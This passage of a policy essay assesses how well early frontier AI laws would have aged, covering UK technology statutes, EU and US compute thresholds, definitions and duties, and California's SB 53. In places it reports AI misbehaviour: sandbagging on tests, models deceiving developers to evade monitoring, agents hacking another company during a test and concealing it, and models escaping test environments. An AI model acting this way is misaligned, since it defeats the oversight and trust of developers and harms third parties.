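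The Online Safety Act is the closest of these laws to a frontier AI Act, and it is not very encouraging for either side. It went out of date before it came into force, as advocates of waiting would expect. But the government had spent four and a half years preparing it, and that did not help because the technology changed at the end.

### Which parts aged

The table sets out how long each problem lasted, counting from when the technology or the law around it changed.

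| Part of the law | What overtook it | Repair | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an embryo (1990) | Cloning without fertilisation, 1997 | Lords ruling in 2003, new wording in 2008 | 6 years, then nearly 12 |
| Ban on one method of cloning (1990) | The same | Cloning Act, 2001 | Nearly 5 years |
| 14-day limit (1990) | Longer embryo culture, 2016 | None | 10 years so far, if it is obsolete |
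| Rules on access to communications data (2014) | High Court ruling, 2015 | Regulations, 2018 | Just over 3 years |
| Offence of modifying a computer (1990) | Large denial-of-service attacks, 2000 | Act of 2006, in force in 2008 | About 8 years |
| No defence for security researchers (1990) | Growth of the security industry | Promised in 2025 | Nearly 7 years since the campaign began |
| Services covered by the Online Safety Act (2023) | ChatGPT, 2022 | Power to make regulations, 2026 | Nearly 4 years, unfinished |

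On this count, four years looks like a reasonable guess for how long a badly fitting rule lasts, and perhaps an optimistic one. Only the communications data rules were clearly fixed sooner, and the courts forced ministers to make that change.

The definitions and descriptions that aged worst depended on how something worked: fertilisation, modification of data, users posting to other users. Wording about the wrong itself, such as unauthorised access, lasted much better, as did the embryo law's main duty, to get a licence first. A compute threshold is more like the wording about fertilisation, because it describes how developers happen to make powerful models now. A duty to look for dangerous capabilities before release is more like the wording about unauthorised access, so I expect it to last longer.

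The hacking offence has lasted because it covers almost any unauthorised access, but that breadth means it also covers security researchers. A broad duty on AI developers could likewise stay current for decades and still catch people nobody meant to burden, such as academics who test models for flaws. Exemptions for them would need as much care as the duties, and ministers have found it hard to add one to the hacking offence later.

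The faulty definition did little damage in the six years before the Lords settled the law, because the HFEA first licensed the creation of cloned human embryos afterwards, in 2004. A gap that long would probably matter much more at the pace of frontier AI.

Four cases can't establish how British technology laws usually age. People remember these Acts partly because something interesting happened to them, and are less likely to bring up a law that worked for thirty years without incident or that everybody ignored. The dates are also open to argument. Repairing the cloning ban took nearly five years counting from Dolly, but nineteen days counting from the High Court's ruling. And no one can observe the laws Parliament would have written if it had waited. An embryo Act passed in 1998 would surely have dealt with cloning, but Britain would have had no statutory regulator for embryo research for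 eight more years.

A fairer test would start with every technology Act that Parliament passed in a set period, such as the 1980s and 1990s, with the period chosen before anyone looked at how the Acts turned out. Researchers could then record which provisions Parliament, ministers or the courts later had to correct, and how long each correction took.

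## Whether compute thresholds set in 2023 went out of date

Critics of early AI laws often focus on the compute threshold, because ordinary progress can make any fixed number of operations out of date. The United States and the European Union each set a threshold in 2023, and researchers have since estimated how many models exceed each one.

### Why the two governments chose different numbers

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute to report to the federal government. The order also covered computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold for clusters as $10^{20}$ operations a second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

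A cluster at the American limit, running at full speed, would reach the order's model threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that training usually achieves only 20% to 60% of the chips' theoretical speed. At those rates, the run would take roughly three to eight weeks. American cloud companies also had to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines. The order set a much lower threshold, $10^{23}$ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

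EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 with a general threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the American one. Crossing it brings heavier duties than crossing the American threshold. A developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" (the article is reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if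 it is just as capable.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that neither number had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues did not really defend the choices, but they thought the EU had probably picked $10^{25}$ to cover models as capable as the best ones at the time of drafting. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. The EU therefore set its threshold at about half of GPT-4's training compute, and the US at nearly five times GPT-4's. On those figures, the EU rules covered the best models that already existed, while the US reporting requirement would apply to the next generation.

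### How many models crossed each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, and 22 more that it could not confidently rule out. The first was GPT-4, in March 2023. Developers announced about two a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The total must be higher by now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass that threshold in the coming months.

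Many of these figures are rough. Where a developer published too little to calculate from, Epoch inferred the training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used the same method to estimate $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ for Claude 3 Opus, so the true figure could easily be under the threshold.

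| Model | Epoch's estimate of training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU line | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.1 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.8 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 6.4 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ | 15 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 46 | High precision |

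Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 were above $10^{26}$. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass that threshold. President Donald Trump had revoked the executive order a month earlier. So, as far as Epoch could tell, nobody released a model above the general American threshold while the order was in force, although some companies may have had to report models still in training. The threshold had not gone out of date when Trump revoked the order after fifteen months.

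The EU's threshold looks much less outdated if one counts companies instead of models. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that about 5 to 15 developers would have the heavier duties, according to a statement among the *AI Act Documents*. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Some of the twelve may never have offered their models in the EU. So in mid-2025 the threshold probably still covered about as many companies as the drafters expected.

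The number of models above the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold is unlikely to stay small. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. The largest data centre could already do more than 20 training runs on the scale of GPT-4 every month, or about one every day and a half (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). In 2023, only a few companies could afford a run of that size.

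### The arithmetic of a fixed line

Two opposing trends make a fixed compute threshold less accurate. Developers need less compute over time to reach the same capability, but they also use far more compute for their largest models.

Suppose that efficiency improves threefold each year. A capability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023 would then take, three years later,

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^{3}} = \frac{10^{25}}{27} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

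Suppose also that the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold each year. Over the same three years the frontier rises by a factor of

$$5^{3} = 125.$$

The evidence for the growth rate is fairly good. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Three years of growth at the low and high ends of that interval would multiply frontier training compute by 64 and 216, respectively.

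Published figures for the very largest runs suggest slower growth. In the September 2026 copy of its findings, Epoch AI named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 24 times the training compute of GPT-4. If nobody had trained anything larger by then, the record grew by a factor of only about 2.5 a year between March 2023 and September 2026. But developers rarely publish these figures, so a larger run may well have gone unreported.

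Growth in training compute may also slow for practical reasons. About a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027, though they could respond by using more chips.

The efficiency rate is much harder to estimate. Erben and colleagues say that experiments at the frontier's scale are prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly rather than gradually. A threefold gain each year is a working assumption, so the table below also shows twofold and fivefold gains. It starts both trends at $10^{25}$ in 2023 to keep the numbers simple.

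| Assumed yearly rates | Compute needed in 2026 for a 2023 capability | Largest models in 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency 2 times, frontier 2.5 times | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 125 |
| Efficiency 2 times, frontier 4 times | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 512 |
| Efficiency 3 times, frontier 5 times | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 3,375 |
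| Efficiency 5 times, frontier 6 times | $8 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{27}$ | 27,000 |

Even at the slowest rates, a threshold still at $10^{25}$ in 2026 is too low, because it covers models with a sixteenth of the compute of the largest ones. It is also too high, because it misses new models that match the capabilities of the best 2023 model using an eighth of its compute.

The smaller figure applies only to new models. A model trained in 2022 with $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP did not become as capable as GPT-4 when methods improved. The best-funded companies are also unlikely to fall below the threshold by becoming more efficient. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models, so the models the threshold misses will mostly come from companies some way behind the leaders.

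### Capability that training compute leaves out

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. A system can also produce many answers to the same question and pick the best. Both methods use extra compute each time the model runs (run-time compute), and neither the EU's threshold nor the American one counted it.

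*Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates how much run-time compute could matter. A capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only $10^{24}$ in one that uses a lot of run-time compute. These figures are only illustrative, but if the hundredfold gap were right, the shift to run-time compute would distort the threshold more than four years of threefold annual efficiency gains, which come to a factor of 81.

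Run-time compute also makes a model's capability depend on how much a user spends. A regulator could test a model at release and find that it cannot do something dangerous, and a customer with a bigger budget could then get it to do that thing without further training.

Erben and colleagues reply that customers do this after the developer has finished, so it falls outside a threshold for developers. They would count the compute when a developer uses the same methods during training. This is a sensible answer to who should have the duties, but it does not make training compute a better predictor of what a model can do once in use.

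Training has changed too. Developers once used most of their training compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which trains the model further on particular skills, can improve those skills a lot with relatively little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to post-training. Erben and colleagues describe a worst case in which developers keep reusing old models and improve them with little additional compute, so that capabilities rise while training compute barely increases. A compute threshold would then be useless. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but acknowledged that a year earlier they would not have expected the shift they were already seeing.

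Compute is no longer a very good way to rank the best models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, though Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more again. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

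Some disputes are about which compute to count. The AI Act's preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model writes. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave it out, because a developer can reuse the data for other models and a regulator could hardly tell which model wrote it. When a developer merges several models into one, such as ten of $10^{25}$ FLOP each, they would count only the largest, although they concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

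### Raise the line or lower it

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to apply the AI Act to general-purpose models. One was the study of thresholds by Erben and colleagues, which represents their views, not the Commission's.

They recommended raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP. They argued that at $10^{25}$ the Act would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator would not have enough staff to examine them. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and suggested reviewing it twice a year. Because frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year, each six-month review would have to allow for a doubling.

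The $10^{26}$ threshold that the Joint Research Centre recommended would not have lasted long either. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* gives a median projection of 10 notable models above $10^{26}$ by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027. If the count grew steadily in between, it would have passed 20 in about August 2026, ten months after the recommendation was published. The projection for early 2027 ranges from 10 models to 80. But on the median figures, a government that took a year to raise its threshold to $10^{26}$ would have adopted one that was already out of date.

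Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch the frontier, where new and poorly understood capabilities appear first, but not if the aim is to control a particular danger. A model that gives useful help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a rival trains a model a hundred times larger. If training a model capable of such help took $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023 and efficiency tripled each year, a law meant to control it would need a threshold near $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by 2026.

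Two governments with the same threshold in 2023 could therefore both update it correctly and end up with thresholds more than three thousand times apart. A minister with the power to change the threshold would still have to decide which government's approach to follow, and DSIT's "dynamic thresholds" did not settle that choice.

Most of the AI Act's wording supports raising the compute threshold over time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". But the Act's stated reasons for a change are "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to control a danger, while better hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to follow the frontier.

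Lowering the line to $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would cover many more models than the 33 above $10^{25}$, and a lot of them would be old models that never had the dangerous capability. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above $10^{23}$, though fewer would be above the lowered line. Lawmakers could exempt models trained before a certain date, but Erben and colleagues warn that this would complicate the rules considerably. They would lower the line only as a last resort and use other legal tools to deal with small but dangerous models.

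The danger can also change as society adapts, for example if defenders use AI to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. A capability that was alarming in 2023 might then need no special rule in 2026. Regulators therefore have reason to check whether a danger persists, but adaptation, unlike efficiency, is hard to express as a yearly rate.

### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

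Most defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that compute measures danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which said that a British frontier AI bill might use one, says the main reason to use them is that they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024, not the Joint Research Centre study with the same main title) likewise lists "initial filter" among their functions.

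A filter has to be cheap, early and hard to cheat. Compute does well on all three. A developer knows the likely total one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Outsiders can check it in two ways: from the hardware, by the multiplication of chips, speed and time described earlier, or from the design of the model, by the formula

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D.$$

Training compute can be estimated as $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active in each step and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The 6 is there because processing one token takes about $2N$ operations to make a prediction and $4N$ to correct the parameters afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A more detailed calculation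 gives $4.06 \times 10^{25}$, about 7% more. If a developer's hardware records showed a very different total from the formula, the regulator would have a good reason to ask questions.

A compute threshold can be fairly inaccurate without doing much harm, provided that somebody corrects its mistakes. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is safe enough to escape the heavier duties, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Hooker objects that small models can outperform large ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate a risky small model, so the threshold need not be lowered each time one appears.

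The biology model ESM3 was trained on about $10^{24}$ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. The American order's lower threshold for biological models would probably have covered ESM3 automatically. Under the EU's route, officials must notice the model, gather evidence and make a decision that the developer may dispute. This reply depends on that work being manageable. It may be for a handful of models a year, but it would not be if efficient small models became the main source of danger, because the regulator would have to decide nearly every case individually and the threshold would save it little work.

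Compute predicts general ability much better than it predicts any particular skill. Erben and colleagues report that models with more pre-training compute predict text more accurately, but that compute is not a reliable guide to performance on individual tasks. Help with a pathogen is one such task, so a compute threshold is better suited to deciding which developers should run tests than to deciding which models are dangerous. The EU's threshold still served the first purpose in 2025, because every model that Epoch thought was near the frontier was above it. In terms of the earlier illustrative calculation, the threshold had come to fit poorly but still did some good.

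### Capability tests, spending and revenue

The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. Another Joint Research Centre study, summarised in the Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining several standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one weighted score. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its score passed a threshold based on a reference model that the regulator chooses.

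A threshold based on test scores avoids the problem of efficiency, since it would cover a small model with a high score. It would also capture the effect of run-time compute if the testers let the model use plenty. But a regulator would lose the early warning that training compute gives. Scores depend on how testers phrase the questions, so a low score may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

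Tests also go out of date. Once all the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, the scores no longer show which is more capable. The regulator would also face the same choice as with compute when it picked the reference model. Keeping GPT-4 for good would track a fixed level of ability and cover more and more models, while moving to a newer model each year would track the frontier.

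A threshold could also be based on training cost. The amount of compute it allowed would rise on its own, because compute gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues cite a price fall of about 1.35 times a year, at which rate a fixed budget would buy about 2.5 times as much compute after three years. That is far less than the 125 times by which the frontier may have grown. They also doubt that anyone could measure cost consistently, since it is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments. They put $10^{25}$ FLOP at roughly \$7 million, whereas Epoch AI puts the cost of a model of that scale at tens of millions.

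Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on a developer's total research spending or revenue. This might have dealt better with GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. It puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about \$5 billion in 2024 and a projected \$9 billion in 2025. A \$1 billion spending threshold, for example, would have covered OpenAI in both years, regardless of which models it released or how it trained them.

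A company's accounts are also easier to audit than its training runs, and ministers would not need to revise the figure every six months. But a small company with a dangerous model would fall below the threshold, and a small company could build a narrow model like ESM3. Revenue is a worse measure than spending here, because a new developer can train a very powerful model before it has sold anything. A developer threshold would suit duties that concern how a company behaves, such as publishing a safety policy or reporting incidents, but it would be a poor way to find a particular dangerous model.

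Another possible measure is the number of users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a Joint Research Centre study that supports it. Counting users would identify models whose mistakes or biases could affect millions of people. But a model that helps a terrorist is dangerous even with one user, so this measure cannot replace the others.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to judging models by a single number. EU lawmakers first based the AI Act on how people use AI, whatever the technology, and added compute thresholds when systems such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE's objection is a sound account of what went wrong with the $10^{25}$ threshold, but it is less clear what a developer should check instead, several weeks before training starts, to find out whether the law applies.

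## Whether definitions and duties written in 2023 would still fit

A frontier AI Act needs wording as well as a numerical threshold to define which models and companies it covers and what those companies must do. If Parliament had passed one in early 2024, its drafters would probably have taken much of the wording from documents the government had just published. That wording can now be compared with three years of events and with the laws other governments have passed.

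### The definitions that Britain had

DSIT's March 2023 white paper described "foundation models" as an emerging type of general-purpose AI, trained on vast quantities of data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. That description would still fit the models behind ChatGPT in 2026, because it doesn't specify a design or level of capability.

California's legislature chose very similar words two years later. Its SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. (The wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws.)

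This definition covers too much. In 2023 DSIT could say that relatively few organisations developed foundation models, but a law putting duties on every developer would by now cover university groups and small companies whose models are nowhere near the frontier. California avoids this by adding a compute threshold and, for the heavier duties, a minimum annual revenue of $500 million. The 2023 wording would have lasted, but only with similar thresholds.

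*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, ties the government's other term, "frontier AI", to "today's most advanced models". If a court took "today" to mean the day somebody applies the law, the definition would keep up with the technology, even if the design of the models changed. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used the same definition and noted separately that "as of October 2023" it mainly covered huge neural networks built on the transformer, the design behind current language models.

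But a moving definition is awkward to apply. Read strictly, it covers only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders would have no duties. A company could also stop being covered overnight because a rival had released something better, although its own model was as dangerous as before. And if a rival is still using the most advanced model privately, nobody else can tell whether they have fallen behind it. The phrase works better as a statement of purpose, which is roughly how California uses it. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, and state officials must check whether that definition still fits the models at the frontier.

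By February 2024 DSIT had stopped relying on the summit's term and wrote instead about "highly capable general-purpose AI". It listed AI agents separately, as an emerging kind of system that uses tools such as the internet to complete long, multi-step tasks. That distinction is now dated, since companies build agents by giving tools to their general-purpose models. A 2024 Act would still have covered most leading agents through the models they run on. But if Parliament had given agents separate duties, developers would now face two overlapping sets of duties for the same product.

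DSIT's February 2024 description of the companies it wanted to regulate would have caused more trouble. It defined them as organisations that put large resources into designing, building and pre-training the most capable models. This was accurate at the time. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, said that developers spent the vast majority of their compute on pre-training and that models learned most of their core capabilities then. Post-training has since become much more important. Within a year, a company that downloaded someone else's model and improved it with a great deal of post-training could have argued that the Act did not apply, because it had not pre-trained anything. SB 53 closes this gap by counting the compute that a developer uses to modify an earlier model.

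### The gap in the EU's 2021 proposal

The European Commission had a much bigger problem with its first draft of the AI Act, which it published in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The draft's heaviest duties depended on a system's intended purpose. For example, software for sorting job applications or deciding who could borrow money was high-risk.

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the high-risk rules in the EU's draft AI Act would have applied only when somebody adapted the model for a listed use. A company could have trained an extremely capable model and sold access to it without any duties under those rules. The draft did cover chatbots to some extent, since it required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. But it had no category for the model itself, and negotiators had to add one before the Act became law in 2024. Britain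 could have made the same mistake, since the duty that DSIT planned in its white paper would have fallen only on regulators.

The gap in the EU's 2021 draft is probably the best example that advocates of waiting have. If the EU had passed that draft quickly, its new law would have had no rules for the most important AI systems of the decade. But by late 2023, negotiators in Brussels and officials in London both had a category for general-purpose models, and it is still the basis of the newer laws. The closest thing to another missing category since then is AI agents, which British officials had already described.

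### The nine processes and the later rules

The UK government also had a list of possible duties in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the voluntary guide it published before the Bletchley summit. The table compares the guide's nine processes with SB 53 and with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on the riskiest models.

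| Process in the 2023 guide | EU Code of Practice (safety chapter) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling: decide in advance which risk levels trigger which safeguards | Recurs, as a safety framework with risk tiers | Recurs, as a published framework with thresholds and safeguards |
| Model evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) | Recurs, usually with outside evaluators | Partly: developers must describe how they assess models and use third parties |
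| Model reporting and information sharing | Recurs: reports on models and serious incidents go to the EU's AI Office | Recurs: a public report at release, and incident reports to the state |
| Security controls, including for model weights | Recurs | Recurs, for unreleased weights |
| A way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Partly, as one way to monitor a released model | Partly: the public can report critical incidents to the state |
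| Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks | Not here; the AI Act has a separate rule | Absent |
| Research on the risks of AI | No separate duty | No duty on developers |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Recurs | Partly, for catastrophic risks |
| Controls and audits of training data | Partly: filtering data is an example of a safeguard | Absent |

The first four processes appear in both later texts and are the ones a frontier AI law would have needed most. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar core duties. Large developers must publish their approach to safety and report incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days California normally allows.

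The dangers developers have to look for have hardly changed either. In 2023 the government wanted them to test for help with cyberattacks, for deception and manipulation, for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and for models that act against the wishes of their users and developers. The EU Code names the same four areas. SB 53 covers the same weapons and adds nuclear ones. It also covers cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control, but it does not list manipulation as a separate danger.

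Most of what is new in SB 53 has little to do with advances in AI. A large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also extends protections for whistleblowers. The 2023 guide did not mention whistleblowers, but Parliament could have protected employees who report a danger that year without understanding large language models.

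The process on misuse, one of the nine, would have fitted the industry less well over time. The government wrote it for companies that run their models on their own servers, where they can filter requests and ban users. It acknowledged that developers who release a model for anyone to download cannot use many of these methods. A statutory duty to monitor users would have made sense for OpenAI, but a company like DeepSeek would have found it nearly impossible to meet once people had downloaded its models.

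### Internal use, escaped tests and model reasoning

An early law might also have overlooked some dangers that became obvious only later, such as companies using powerful models internally before or instead of releasing them. A developer can give an unreleased model access to the company's code and computers for months without any customer seeing the model.

The UK government's 2023 guide warned that a high-risk system could cause harm during internal deployment, and it listed internal use as a stage that might need its own safeguards. But a statute could easily have missed this risk by attaching its duties to release. Under the model clause set out earlier, a developer must take reasonable steps to find dangerous capabilities "before releasing" a model, so it could run an untested model internally for a year without breaking the rule. The regulator would at least know that the model existed,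 because the developer has to report it before training starts.

California's drafters faced the same difficulty. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the drafters had to cover internal use separately. A large developer's framework must address the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. The EU's position is less clear, since the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. Adding "or using it extensively within the company" to the model clause would have solved the problem. A drafter in 2023 could have thought of that without seeing the models of 2026, though one concerned mainly with chatbots might not have.

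Tests in which a model attacks outside systems, as when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, are a harder case. In 2023 the government treated testing as a safeguard. The one danger it saw was that outside evaluators who downloaded a model might let it leak, so it advised companies to restrict evaluators' access. It gave no advice on what to do if the model attacked somebody else during a test.

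That is understandable, because the agents of 2023 were not very good. Officials wrote in the UK government's discussion paper that agents struggled with most tasks, often getting stuck in loops or failing at crucial steps. A law written then could even have added to the danger if it had required developers to test their models' hacking skills without specifying where to run the tests, because such tests can go wrong.

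A broad duty would have helped with part of this. The guide advised companies to consider extra safeguards before giving a model tools or internet access. If the Act had required reasonable steps to prevent severe harm from "developing, testing or using" a model, a regulator could have asked why the test environment was not secure. A duty only to test for dangerous capabilities would not have covered the security of that environment.

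The 2023 wording on incident reporting holds up surprisingly well. The UK government wanted companies to report any incident in which an AI system, "deployed or not", caused substantial harm or came close to it. An AI system breaking into another company during a test would probably qualify.

It is less certain that SB 53, written two years later, would require a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

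- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

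An attack on another company's computers that injures nobody would not fall under the first or third part, and would almost certainly be too small for the second. Only the fourth might apply, because the agents tried to conceal their actions. If the test was meant to measure hacking and not deception, the exception for tests would not protect the developer. But lawyers could argue about whether the agents were deceiving the developer or the company they attacked, and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

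The British government could write broadly because its guide was voluntary. SB 53 carries civil penalties, and a company facing a fine will want to know exactly what it has to report. Drafters of a British law would have been under the same pressure to be precise and might not have kept "close to" causing substantial harm, so the guide's broad wording doesn't show that Britain would have had the better law.

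The third gap is monitoring a model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, and a developer can read these, or have another model read them, for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. The 2023 guide contains nothing on this. Officials knew about asking a model to think "step by step", but they described it only as a way to improve its answers to maths and logic problems.

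A duty to take reasonable steps could have included this monitoring as soon as it became useful, and a new version of the code of practice could have explained it. The EU's Code does something similar, giving transparency into a model's reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard without requiring it. This seems wise, because the written steps may not always reflect what leads a model to its answer, and future models may not write them out in a form people can read. An Act that required the method by name could therefore have gone out of date faster than one that never mentioned it.

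### How much the shared headings prove

A sceptic could say that the table makes the 2023 guide look better than it should, because the later laws resemble it partly through a shared reliance on company practice. In SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers had already made it industry best practice to write and publish safety frameworks. The British guide also collected what companies were doing or considering. So the resemblance shows that the companies could accept these duties, which matters for a law's survival, but it is not independent evidence that the duties work.

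Duties under the same heading can also differ greatly in strength. Under responsible capability scaling, the government advised companies to prepare to pause development if a model reached a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards were in place. The EU Code keeps something close to this, since a developer that follows it should proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. SB 53 does not specify when a developer must stop. It requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but the developer can change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule allows changes such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its promise to pause.

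The duties in California's bills changed a great deal in a single year. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, but the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 called it "much narrower" than SB 1047, with a very light-touch approach that relied on transparency. The change came mainly from Newsom's veto and the expert report he then commissioned, so it reflects what could pass more than it reflects the technology. Ministers might likewise now find a British Act from early 2024 too strict or too weak, but that would be a political disagreement and would not make the Act obsolete.

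The sceptic's strongest point is that safety tests from 2023 would no longer be enough. The UK government's discussion paper described safety testing that year as ad hoc, with no established standards or scientific grounding. A test from that period might have measured whether an agent could finish a hacking task at all. By 2026 evaluators also needed to know whether it would stay inside the test environment and whether it would behave the same way when nobody was testing it. Officials had expected such problems. They advised companies to test models again after release, particularly when new developments had made earlier results obsolete, and warned that better prompts, tools and supporting software could make a model more capable at little cost.

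If Parliament had written the 2023 tests into an Act, they would have gone out of date. It would have done better to require what the guide said evaluators should have: enough time, versions of the model without its safety measures, the ability to fine-tune it, and access to the other parts of the finished product, such as its filters. All of that would still be useful in 2026, because it does not depend on which test the evaluators run. An Act requiring these things would also have given the AI Safety Institute a legal claim to the access that some developers did not provide in 2024.

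The test methods belonged in the code of practice. A code issued in early 2024 would have needed revising within a year, when the first reasoning models appeared, and again once agents were capable enough to break out of a test environment.

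## Whether powers to update AI rules are used in time

The model clause set out earlier relies on a minister to correct the compute threshold once experts report that it no longer fits. The European Commission has had a similar power since the AI Act became law in 2024. By mid-November 2026 it had not used that power, although experts and governments had been asking for a change for more than a year.

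### How the EU can move its threshold

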